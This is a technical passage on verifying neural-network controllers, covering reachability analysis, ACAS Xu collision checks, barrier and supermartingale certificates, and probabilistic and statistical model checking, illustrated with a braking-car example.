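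The bounds can be too wide to settle the check. For example, a network with output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, has a maximum of 1 for x between −1 and 1, so it meets a requirement that the output never exceed 1.5. But each ReLU node lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 and the check is inconclusive. This bound is too high because interval arithmetic bounds each node separately, although the two nodes cannot both be 1 for the same x.

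One common remedy is to split the input region at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second node is always zero, so the bound becomes 1, and the other half works the same way. Another is to bound each node by a linear function of the input instead of a constant. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and these bounds add up to 1 without any splitting. Modern verifiers combine both methods. In the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially, and if the verifier times out, the engineer still doesn't know whether the network is safe.

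The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers first stored the policy as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five possible instructions: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

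In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a method that assumes a node is active or inactive only when it has to. Once it had fixed about a tenth of the nodes, bounds often determined the rest. Proving a property about a distant, much slower intruder took 394,517 seconds in total for 41 networks, or about 2.7 hours each, and four more networks timed out. Checking a property about an intruder straight ahead took about 11 minutes per network.

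The same experiments show how proof time grows with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to the values in one arbitrarily chosen input could alter the network's advice. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for changes of up to 0.1.

These times are now out of date. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that six tools proved one ACAS Xu property in 1.7 to 19 seconds, and that times for another ranged from 2.9 to 76 seconds. The properties and computers may differ from those of 2017, but better algorithms probably account for much of the drop from hours to seconds.

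Finding the whole unsafe region still takes much longer than finding out whether there is one. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four methods on VCAS, a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. All four look for the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision:

| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
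| PREMAP (approximate) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but it left out almost a tenth of the unsafe region. That is good enough for deciding where to retrain a network but not for certifying one, because the missing part could contain states that the aircraft will encounter. All four rows concern the same deterministic network, so the difference in time comes from how complete the answer has to be, not from randomness in the system. The gap between methods also varies with the task. For a network that lands a simulated spacecraft, ε-ProVe took 12.2 seconds and RF-ProVe took 59, with similar coverage.

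### Following a set of states through the loop

A proof about single decisions does not show that the car stops. For that, the checker has to follow the whole set of possible states from one step to the next. If X₀ is the set of starts, the reachable sets are

R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Rₜ }.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose each one in a simpler shape. *Reach-SDP* (2020) does this for a linear plant with a neural controller. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe from every starting state. Otherwise, the controller may really reach an unsafe state, or the unsafe states may lie only in the extra space between the exact set and the edge of its shape.

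The braking car shows how false alarms arise. Suppose its controller brakes fully when the gap is below 32 metres, does not brake above 35 metres, and brakes gradually harder as the gap shrinks from 35 to 32 metres. This controller is safe from every start in the region. A checker that encloses the starts in one box, with gaps of 30 to 40 metres and speeds of 18 to 20 m/s, can only bound the deceleration between 0 and 8 m/s². It must therefore allow for a car that is 30 metres away at 20 m/s and does not brake. After thirteen steps, that car is 24.8 metres from the obstacle, still at 20 m/s, and needs 25 metres to stop.

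No real run reaches that state, because the controller would have braked from the first step. Such a false alarm is called a spurious counterexample, and simulating the loop from the suspected starting state shows that it is false. Cutting the region into slices one metre wide removes this false alarm. For a gap of 30 to 31 metres, the lower and upper bounds on the deceleration are both exactly 8, so the box no longer contains a car that fails to brake. However, each slice needs its own analysis, and the number of slices multiplies when there are several state variables.

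The excess can compound over many steps. Suppose a system's state has two variables, and each step turns it by 45 degrees around a fixed point. A square of states stays the same size as it turns. If the checker encloses the turned square in a new upright square at every step, the enclosure becomes √2 times as wide each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide as at the start, and after 125 steps about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ times as wide. Better tools slow this growth by using shapes that follow the rotation or by tracking how the variables depend on each other. The survey by Marzari and colleagues nevertheless finds that over-approximation increases with the horizon in a representative method of this kind.

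An annual competition shows what current tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on twelve control problems, all on the same hardware. For three of the tools, the times in seconds on some of the problems were:

| Problem | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
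| drone reaching and holding a height | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | inconclusive |
| robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | inconclusive | 67 | 825 |

The cruise-control problem most resembles the braking car. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. The starting states cover 20 metres of positions for the car ahead but only one metre for the controlled car, and speeds within 0.2 of each other. All three tools proved the controller safe in less time than the manoeuvre takes.

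The drone has twelve state variables, six of which vary at the start. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not verify the controller over the full set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. It succeeded only when the starting range of each varying variable was a hundred times narrower. For the double pendulum, one tool returned an inconclusive result on a controller that the other two proved safe, so such a result may reflect the tool's limits rather than a fault in the controller.

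The two robot controllers are the same size and perform the same task. Their developers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on sets of states instead of single states, so that small changes in the state would have less effect. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first. Developers can therefore shorten verification by changing how they train a controller, though this evidence comes from one task and one pair of networks.

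No tool could prove two of the problems safe from the full set of starting states. In the first, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds, and the controller acts every 20 milliseconds, like the braking controller, for a total of 500 steps. Only CORA proved anything about it, in 227 seconds, after each of the four starting ranges had been cut to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original region. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures grow. In the second, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds under a non-linear speed limit. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful.

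Finding failures was much quicker, because a single bad starting state is enough to show that a controller violates its requirement. Three tools showed this for an aeroplane controller within seven seconds. For this reason, CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them fails.

The fourth tool, immrax, verified the cruise controller in 0.12 seconds, but it models the network as acting continuously instead of once per control period. Because of this difference, immrax found a violation on a single-pendulum problem where the other three tools proved the controller safe. Both results can be correct because they apply to different control loops.

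### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu did not address whether the system prevents collisions, which is its main purpose. Even if a network always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, as one of the properties requires, the aircraft may still collide because the turn is too late or a later instruction reverses it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the complete loop of networks and aircraft.

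The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are exact, the aircraft follows each instruction at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The networks issue an instruction every second. A collision means the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

The method works backwards from collisions. It divides the collision states into 1,267,200 cells and computes, for each cell, which states one second earlier could have led there under each instruction. It then runs the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states to see whether they would have given that instruction. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. In the latter case, it has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision. Because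 of the rounding, the checker only has to run the networks on a finite number of inputs, so the networks' size and internal structure hardly matter.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Rounding might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran reran the same starting states on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. The networks are a neural copy of an early prototype, so the result does not show that the lookup table or later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

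Random simulation would have understated the danger. With the aircraft at the same altitude, an average batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions. With the altitude difference changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. The backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second, but in 150 million same-altitude simulations no collision occurred with the drone flying faster than 452, so an engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that fast drones were safe.

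Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. When the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the check of 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes and found no collisions. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, collisions reappeared. The proof covers only the controller with rounded inputs, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the developers built the rounding into the aircraft's controller. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since rounding usually reduces performance only slightly.

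Computation time depends heavily on the method. An earlier analysis, which followed the states forwards and fixed both aircraft's speeds, took 227 processor-hours on a simpler system with smaller networks. Bak and Tran's method took 60.6 seconds at the same speeds, which is at most about 2.2 processor-hours on their server.

### Certificates that replace the run

A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the states over time. It is a function of the state, and a few conditions on single steps prove the requirement for runs of any length. A barrier certificate B proves that the loop never enters an unsafe state if

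1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s,
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s, and
3. whenever B(s) ≤ 0, also B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ 0.

The function starts at or below zero and no step can take it above zero, so the loop never reaches a state where the function is positive.

For the braking car, let the unsafe states be those in which even full braking is too late, so g ≤ v²/16. One candidate is

B(g, v) = 1 + v²/14 − g.

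Since v²/14 is the stopping distance at a deceleration of 7 m/s², B is at or below zero when the car could stop at that deceleration with a metre to spare. The worst start has B = 1 + 400/14 − 30 = −0.43, so every start meets the first condition. In an unsafe state B is at least 1, which meets the second. If the car travels a distance d during one step with deceleration a, the formulas for its motion give

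new B − old B = d · (1 − a/7).

The car covers at most 40 centimetres per step, so B can rise by at most 0.4. The controller can therefore break the third condition only where B lies between −0.4 and 0, and even there it meets the condition if it brakes at 7 m/s² or more. This means bounding and splitting need to check only single decisions in a narrow strip of states, rather than sequences of 125 steps. The check would also detect the contrived network that stops braking near 19.005 m/s, because the strip includes that speed at a gap of about 27 metres.

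Barrier certificates show that nothing bad happens. To show that the system arrives where it should, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its goal state s*:

V(s*) = 0, V(s) > 0 for every other state s, and V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s) for every other state s.

If V also falls by at least a fixed amount c in every step until the system reaches a target region around the goal, V gives a deadline, because a run that starts at V₀ reaches the region in at most about V₀/c steps. For a car that always brakes at 7 m/s² or more, V can be the speed. It falls by at least 0.14 m/s per step, so a car that starts at 20 m/s stops within 143 steps. Random loops have similar certificates, but their conditions typically apply to the average of V over the possible next states.

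A verifier checks a certificate by examining one step from every relevant state, but someone must first find, among all possible functions, one that passes this check. For the car, an engineer might try functions of the form 1 + v²/k − g. With k = 12, the worst starting state violates the first condition. With k = 16, the controller must brake at exactly 8 m/s² at the edge of the safe region, which few trained networks would do. Values around 14 avoid both problems with some margin. The right form is harder to see in a system with twelve state variables, and the search may need a full check of every candidate.

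A failed candidate certificate is also weak evidence that the controller is unsafe. The controller that waits twelve control periods before applying full braking meets the requirement from the worst start, but B has risen to about 4.4 by the time it brakes, so this certificate cannot prove the controller safe.

Developers increasingly train a second neural network as the certificate. Marzari and colleagues argue in their survey that this only shifts the verification work, because the certificate network must then be verified together with the policy. This check is easier than following the controller through a long run, but for ReLU networks its worst case is still exponential, as it is for checking a single decision.

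For any class of certificates that a computer can list and check one by one, some safe loops have no certificate in the class, so no search through it can succeed for every safe loop, however long it runs. If every safe loop had such a certificate, a program could simulate a loop from its known start while testing the certificates in turn. If the loop were unsafe, the simulation would eventually reach the bad state, and if it were safe, the program would eventually find a certificate. The program would therefore decide a question that Schilling and Zimmermann proved undecidable.

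## Computing the failure probability when the randomness is known

The braking car has 2¹²⁵ possible runs if its tyres may slip in any control period, but many of them pass through the same speeds and gaps. Two runs in the same state with the same number of steps left have the same chance of failing from then on, so a computer needs to calculate it only once.

In the examples below, the tyres slip in each control period with probability 0.01, independently of earlier periods. While they slip, the brakes have no effect and the car keeps its speed. The engineer knows this probability exactly.

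### Working backwards from the last step

Let Pₖ(s) be the probability that a loop in state s enters a failure state within the next k steps. If every state has finitely many possible successors, three rules give this probability, as Bacci and Parker (2022) set out in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

- Pₖ(s) = 1 if s is a failure state,
- P₀(s) = 0 if s is any other state, and
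- Pₖ(s) = Σ p(s → s′) · Pₖ₋₁(s′) otherwise, summed over the successors s′.

The computer calculates P₀ for every state, then P₁, and so on up to the horizon. Suppose the car has one step left and a 1% chance of slipping, and it will fail only if the tyres slip. Then P₁ = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If an earlier state leads to this one after a slip and to a state with no chance of failure after a grip, the earlier state's P₂ is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

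For a controller that always brakes fully, this method gives the exact answer. Each period of grip lowers the speed by 0.16 m/s, so a car that starts at 20 m/s can have only 126 different speeds, and the distance it has covered is always a multiple of 1.6 millimetres. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, there are fewer than 2.4 million combinations of speed and gap.

A learned controller can output any deceleration between zero and 8 m/s², so two runs rarely reach exactly the same state. The engineer can instead divide the speeds and gaps into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and treat all the states in a cell as one. With two outcomes per cell and 125 steps, the calculation takes 10,000 × 2 × 125 = 2.5 million updates. If each update takes 10 microseconds, as one simulated step does, the calculation takes 25 seconds.

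With six state variables instead of two, there are 10¹² cells and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ updates, which would take about 80 years. The work grows in proportion to the horizon, but each extra variable multiplies it by a hundred. For a known start, this is far more computation than the single run that settles a deterministic case. The difference is smaller when the requirement covers a whole region of starting states, because the backward calculation gives a failure probability for every starting cell at once.

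### From an estimate to a guaranteed bound

The result from a 100 by 100 grid is only an estimate, because states in the same cell behave differently. To get a guaranteed upper bound, the checker must use the worst state in each cell at every step, but this grid is too coarse for that bound to be useful. If speeds run from zero to 20 m/s, each cell spans 0.2 m/s, but one period of full braking lowers the speed by only 0.16 m/s. Some states therefore stay in the same speed range after braking, and if the checker uses those states at every step, the modeled car travels at full speed forever.

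Finer cells reduce the problem. A grid with cells of 0.02 m/s by one centimetre, covering gaps up to 40 metres, has four million cells and requires about a billion updates. Even then, rounding can remove an eighth of the braking and add 1.25 metres to the distance travelled over the run. Together these effects use up nearly all of the car's 5-metre margin, so a useful bound needs an even finer grid.

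Practical tools vary the size of the grid cells, using large cells where the controller behaves similarly throughout and small ones where it doesn't. Transition probabilities can also vary within a cell, so the tools store a lower and an upper bound for each probability.

### Controllers that choose actions at random

These limits are especially useful when the controller itself is random, because a network may choose an action with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.95 in a nearby one. Bacci and Parker verify such networks in deterministic plants.

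Suppose that, across one cell, a network brakes with probability between 0.90 and 0.95 and otherwise coasts, and that the failure probability from the next cell is at most 0.01 after braking and at most 0.2 after coasting. The bound for the cell uses the worst case, a braking probability of 0.90, which gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.029. A braking probability of 0.95 would give 0.0195. The checker carries the higher figure backwards, so the final result is at least as high as the true failure probability from any state in the starting region.

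The limits come from the network's weights. For each cell, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score the network can give each action, using linear constraints and an on/off variable for each ReLU unit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and since it preserves their order, limits on the scores give limits on the probabilities. If these limits are too far apart, the tool splits the cell. It samples the network at 1,000 points to look for the best place to cut, but the final limits still come from the optimisation program.

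Bacci and Parker tested this method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each, using a desktop computer with a time limit of three hours. In the bouncing-ball problem, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing. In the cruise-control problem, a car must not run into the one ahead. To save time, the tool can merge a new cell into an earlier one that contains it, at the price of a looser bound. Some of the results were:

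| Problem | Steps | Shape of the cells | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0 | 1 |
| bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 |
| bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 |
| cruise control | 7 | rectangles, coarse, merged | 0.62 | 29 |
| cruise control | 7 | octagons, fine, not merged | 0.031 | 152 |
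| inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles, merged | 0.057 | 71 |

The two cruise-control bounds show how much the method can inflate a computed failure probability. The finer analysis proves that the car fails in at most 3.1 per cent of runs, so the coarser bound of 62 per cent was at least 20 times too high. An engineer who saw only the coarser bound might have rejected an acceptable controller.

The horizons are short, typically the longest that the tool could handle in three hours. Building the cells took most of that time, rather than computing probabilities from them. In the 2026 competition for deterministic controllers, three tools verified 50 steps of a cruise-control problem in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. The two problems have different dynamics, starting regions and networks, and the tools are four years apart, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much time the randomness adds.

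### Random outcomes in the plant

The car's randomness comes from the road, not the controller. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), covers this case for systems whose state consists of whole numbers. Its method puts no time limit on the run and assumes the worst case for choices in the plant that have no known probability.

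The method groups states by their answers to yes/no questions, such as whether x + y is at most 1. It begins with a single question, whether the state is unsafe, and computes the highest failure probability possible under that grouping. If this is below the required threshold, the controller is safe. Otherwise, the method looks for evidence that the danger is real. If it finds that the grouping caused a false alarm, it adds questions to separate the states that led to it.

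A violation is harder to prove in a stochastic loop than in a deterministic one, where one failing run is enough. If the permitted failure probability is 0.2, each failing run may be far less likely than that, so the tool must collect failing runs until their probabilities add up to more than 0.2. It must then check that each run is possible in the plant, that the network would output those actions, and that all the runs can start from the same state. The tool collected more than 10,000 runs in 8 of 32 test cases, and 6 of those cases exceeded the limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes.

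The test problems come from automated planning. In one, a network stacks blocks that sometimes fall, and the state is unsafe if too many lie on the table. Networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 units controlled the systems. Vinzent and colleagues bracketed the failure probability to within 0.05 in 16 of the 32 cases:

- With four blocks and 16 units per layer, it lay between 0.37 and 0.41, and the analysis took 18 seconds.
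- With four blocks and 64 units per layer, it lay between 0.17 and 0.19, and the analysis took about two hours.
- With six blocks and 32 units per layer, it lay between 0.27 and 0.30, and the analysis took about four hours.

In ten of the 16 completed cases, the network failed with probability 0.95 or more. The computation did not finish in any of the four cases where a truck may drop its packages. The method can therefore identify bad controllers and measure how often mediocre ones fail, but no controller in these experiments was shown to have a failure probability low enough for a car.

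A threshold close to the true value also takes longer to check. For one network with a failure probability between 0.27 and 0.28, proving that the probability was below 0.3 took 805 seconds, while proving that it was below 0.5 took 399. The specialised method did far better than general-purpose tools. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five established probabilistic model checkers, and only Storm solved any of the cases. It solved one in 180 seconds, which the specialised method solved in less than 80.

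### Certificates for random loops

A certificate can replace the step-by-step calculation, as it does for deterministic loops. In a random loop, however, an unlucky step may raise the function's value, so the conditions concern its average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a certificate for reaching a target region without first entering an unsafe one. Let p be the required probability of success and let λ = 1/(1 − p). The function V must satisfy four conditions:

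1. V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s,
2. V(s) ≤ 1 for every starting state s,
3. V(s) ≥ λ for every unsafe state s, and
4. in every state outside the target where V(s) ≤ λ, the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(s) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

The loop then succeeds with probability at least p, however long it runs. The value starts at 1 or less and never rises on average, so its average stays at or below 1. Because the value is never negative, the average would exceed 1 if more than one run in λ reached the value λ. At most one run in λ therefore becomes unsafe. A process that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and these functions are known as reach-avoid supermartingales.

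The fixed decrease ε ensures that the loop eventually reaches the target. If the loop only has to avoid unsafe states, an average that never rises is enough.

For the car that always brakes fully, an engineer can find such a function by hand. Let m = g − v²/16 be the distance to spare, which is 5 metres at the start. A period of grip leaves m unchanged, because full braking uses exactly the distance that v²/16 allows for. A slip at speed v uses up 0.02v metres, which is at most 0.4. Consider

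V(g, v) = 10^((5 − m)/0.4) · 1.1^((v − 20)/0.16).

V starts at 1. A slip multiplies it by at most 10, and a period of grip divides it by 1.1. One step therefore multiplies V by at most 0.01 × 10 + 0.99/1.1 = 1 on average, so its expected value never rises.

Once the spare distance is gone, the first factor is at least 10¹²·⁵. The second is at least 1/1.1¹²⁵, because 125 periods of grip bring the car to a stop. Their product, V, is therefore at least 21 million in every unsafe state, so the probability that the car fails is at most 1 in 21 million. This argument does not require listing or simulating runs.

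### Checking a certificate that is a neural network

For a learned controller, the certificate is usually a second network, so the average in condition 4 has no simple formula. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) bounds this average by dividing the range of the noise into pieces. For example, if the noise is equally likely to fall in either of two pieces, and the certificate's value is at most 3 for one and at most 5 for the other, the average is at most 4. Smaller pieces give a tighter bound but need more evaluations of the certificate network.

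The checker also has to cover infinitely many states, so it tests the condition at the points of a grid and requires a decrease of more than τK at each one. Here τ is the grid spacing and K bounds how steeply the quantities in the condition can change. The extra decrease guarantees that the condition also holds between the points.

Lechner and colleagues point out that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that grid methods for deterministic systems have the same limitation. Randomness adds the need to divide the noise into pieces. A deterministic check evaluates one next state per grid point, while a stochastic check evaluates every piece of the noise. Dividing each of two independent disturbances into ten pieces therefore multiplies the work per point by 100. This increase is considerable, but it doesn't grow with the horizon, and with few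 sources of noise it may be smaller than the increase from adding one more state variable.

In 2022 experiments, Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together, with a three-hour time limit. The highest success probabilities they could prove were 93.3 per cent for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum with noise, and 90.4 per cent for steering around two obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the controllers may do much better. However, proving that a car crashes in at most one run in ten is not enough to justify putting it on the road.

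Training a controller together with its certificate is also easier than checking a finished controller, because training can change a controller that is hard to certify. When Žikelić and colleagues kept three briefly trained controllers fixed, they could not certify any of them. When they let the controllers change, they certified two, with success probabilities of 96.7 and 80.9 per cent. The fixed controllers may have been unsafe, so the failures don't prove that the method is weak. But a verifier who receives a finished network isn't allowed to retrain it.

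### Why high reliability needs a fine grid

The grid becomes finer as the required success probability rises. For 90 per cent, V has to rise from 1 at the start to 10 at the edge of the unsafe region, and for 99.9999 per cent it has to rise to a million over the same distance. A steeper V has a larger K, which requires a smaller spacing τ.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) address this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. They train the network to output the natural logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8 for the same requirement. The fourth condition becomes

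log(average of exp(V(next state))) ≤ V(s) − ε,

where V now stands for the logarithm. This average is harder to keep low than a plain average of V, because the exponential gives more weight to bad outcomes, but the gentler slope more than makes up for it. In an example with a required probability of 99.99 per cent, the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times as coarse in each direction. With two state variables, that means over 3,600 times fewer points.

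Overestimating a function's slope has the same effect as the function being steep, because the checker must use the highest slope it cannot rule out. Finding a network's exact maximum slope is intractable, so tools use upper bounds. Badings and colleagues tighten these bounds by accounting for how strongly each unit affects the next layer, which lowers the bound for a small example network from 10 to 6. Adding a second technique, which treats each ReLU as the average of the functions x and |x|, lowers it to 4. Their tool also refines the grid only around points where the test fails and a finer grid could help.

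With these changes, they report proving success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent, or at most one failure in a million runs. The best result in the 2022 experiments was about one failure in 30 runs. However, their method also adjusts the controller during the search, so the results do not show that the same reliability can be proved for any good controller that is already trained.

The bound can also be improved. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a system cannot reach an unsafe state immediately if each step changes the state by only a limited amount. If the average of V falls to γ times its previous value in every step, and an unsafe state is at least N steps away, the failure probability is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. In one example with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, this lowers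 the bound from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent without making V steeper.

The same work shows how quickly certificates can fail as a task becomes more complicated. A point whose state is just two coordinates has to move through nine rooms without touching the walls. The method could not certify a controller for the whole journey, and the trained controller sometimes hit a wall in plotted runs. Splitting the journey into trips between rooms, with four hours allowed for each, gave proven success probabilities such as 57.7, 72.3 and 75.1 per cent. The probabilities of successive trips multiply, so three trips at 72 per cent would guarantee only 37 per cent for the journey.

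### Proving that the system arrives on time

Certificates can also bound how long the system takes to reach its target. Lechner and colleagues show that if the certificate V falls by at least ε per step on average until the system arrives, the average number of steps is at most V₀/ε, where V₀ is the starting value of V. The probability of needing t steps or more is at most V₀/(εt).

This bound is too weak for strict deadlines. If V₀/ε is 100 steps, the probability of needing 1,000 steps or more is at most one in ten, and the bound reaches one in a million only when the deadline is 100 million steps. If each step can change V only by a limited amount, a second bound applies, which falls exponentially with t. If V never changes by more than 9ε in one step, a deadline of about 3,000 steps is enough to keep the probability of missing it below one in a million.

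With a deterministic certificate, every run would arrive within about 100 steps. The difference comes from the rare runs with many unlucky steps in a row.

### Treating the noise as an opponent

If each disturbance has a known maximum size, the checker can leave out probability and check whether the requirement holds for every sequence of disturbances within those limits. Tools that follow a set of states can do this by enlarging the set slightly at every step, so the work is similar to checking a deterministic loop with a region of starting states.

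Vinzent and colleagues directly compare computing a probability with assuming the worst. Earlier versions of their method treated every random outcome as an opponent's choice. On the same problems and with the same questions for grouping states, building the groups took only slightly longer with probabilities, because each action had few possible outcomes. The large increase in time came later, when the tool checked whether enough failing runs were real. In six cases that step took more than half the time, and five of those six never finished.

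The worst-case approach fails when the noise is rare but severe. An opponent who controls the road can make the tyres slip in every period, so the car never slows down and no controller passes. But the calculation above proves that full braking fails in at most one run in 21 million.

Limiting the opponent's total influence can combine the advantages of both approaches. For example, the opponent may be allowed at most 12 slips during the 125 control periods. If the car always brakes fully, slips do the most damage at the start, when the car is fastest. The worst run is therefore the same as if the controller waited 12 periods before braking, and it ends 20 centimetres short of the obstacle. A single simulation of 1.25 milliseconds confirms this.

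By the binomial formula, the probability of 13 or more slips is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the failure probability over the 125 steps is below one in a billion. The true value is much lower, because 13 slips spread over the whole run would use up far less than 5 metres. In this case the stochastic check takes hardly longer than the deterministic one, and its overestimate of the failure probability is harmless.

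The calculation is this simple only because the worst moment for a slip is obvious. With a learned controller it may not be, because the controller may react to a slip by braking harder or, if badly trained, by releasing the brakes. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to place 12 slips among 125 periods, so the checker would have to track a set of states that covers them all.

### Adding a safety margin to the noise-free run

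Small disturbances that occur in every step call for a different kind of limit. Suppose the tyres always grip, but in each period an uneven road shifts the car forwards or backwards by up to one centimetre, independently and with an average of zero. An opponent could push it forwards every time, for a total of 1.25 metres. Random shifts partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent errors, gives

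P(total forward shift reaches r at some step) ≤ exp(−r² / (2Hw²)),

where H is the number of steps and w is the largest possible shift in one step. For H = 125 and w = 1 centimetre, the shift stays below 59 centimetres except with a probability of one in a million. The engineer can simulate the car without noise and require it to stay at least 59 centimetres clear of the obstacle. The band around the noise-free run is a probabilistic tube, and shrinking the set of safe states by the width of that band is known as set erosion.

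The margin grows slowly as the allowed failure probability falls, and is 72 centimetres for one in a billion. It also grows only with the square root of the horizon. Over 12,500 steps, the one-in-a-million margin is 5.9 metres, while an opponent could shift the car by 125 metres. The reduction from the worst-case margin is therefore greatest for long runs with many small, independent disturbances.

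These figures assume that an early shift neither grows nor shrinks later, which is true if the controller brakes fully whatever the gap. Other controllers react to each shift:

- If the loop reduces every deviation by a tenth per step, even an opponent can never move the car more than 10 centimetres from its noise-free path. The worst-case check is then almost free of waste, and there is little to gain from probabilities.
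- If the loop enlarges every deviation by 5 per cent per step, a shift of one centimetre at the start becomes about 4.5 metres after 125 steps. The margin then uses up nearly all the spare distance.

The method therefore needs a reliable limit on how much the loop amplifies small differences. For a neural network, that limit comes from the same kind of slope bound that certificates use. If the bound is loose, the margin may be so wide that a safe controller fails the check.

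A margin also can't fix a requirement that doesn't allow for noise. Lechner and colleagues plot the same controller and dynamics with and without disturbances. The system settles at a single point only when there are no disturbances, so the requirement has to be defined as staying within a region where the system may keep moving.

The saving also depends on what the engineer knows about the noise. If the road slopes downhill and pushes the car forward one centimetre each period, the shifts no longer cancel out, and only the full margin of 1.25 metres is enough.

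## Estimating the failure probability from simulated runs

When a loop has too many state variables for an exact calculation, an engineer can simulate it many times and count the failures. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Fix the probability distribution of starting states and disturbances.
3. Choose the largest acceptable failure probability p and the confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of wrongly passing a controller that is worse than p.
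4. Simulate n runs, drawing fresh random numbers for each.
5. Report the number of runs and failures, the resulting bound and its confidence, together with the policy's version and the distribution.

The first step matters because tests support a reliability claim only if they all use the same version of the software (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). The fourth step makes the runs independent, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not on a road, where one icy morning affects many stops. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which a test that follows a failure has its own, unknown probability of failing.

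### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the true failure probability is p or more. One run then succeeds with probability at most 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the number of clean runs needed:

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and for small p the formula is very close to 3/p. The second and third columns below show the time needed to simulate the braking car at 1.25 milliseconds per run.

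| p or ε | Clean runs to show that the failure probability is below p | Time, one processor | Runs to estimate it to within ε | Time, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4 seconds | 1.8 million | 38 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 62 minutes | 1.8 × 10¹² | 73 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 43 days | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 73 million years |

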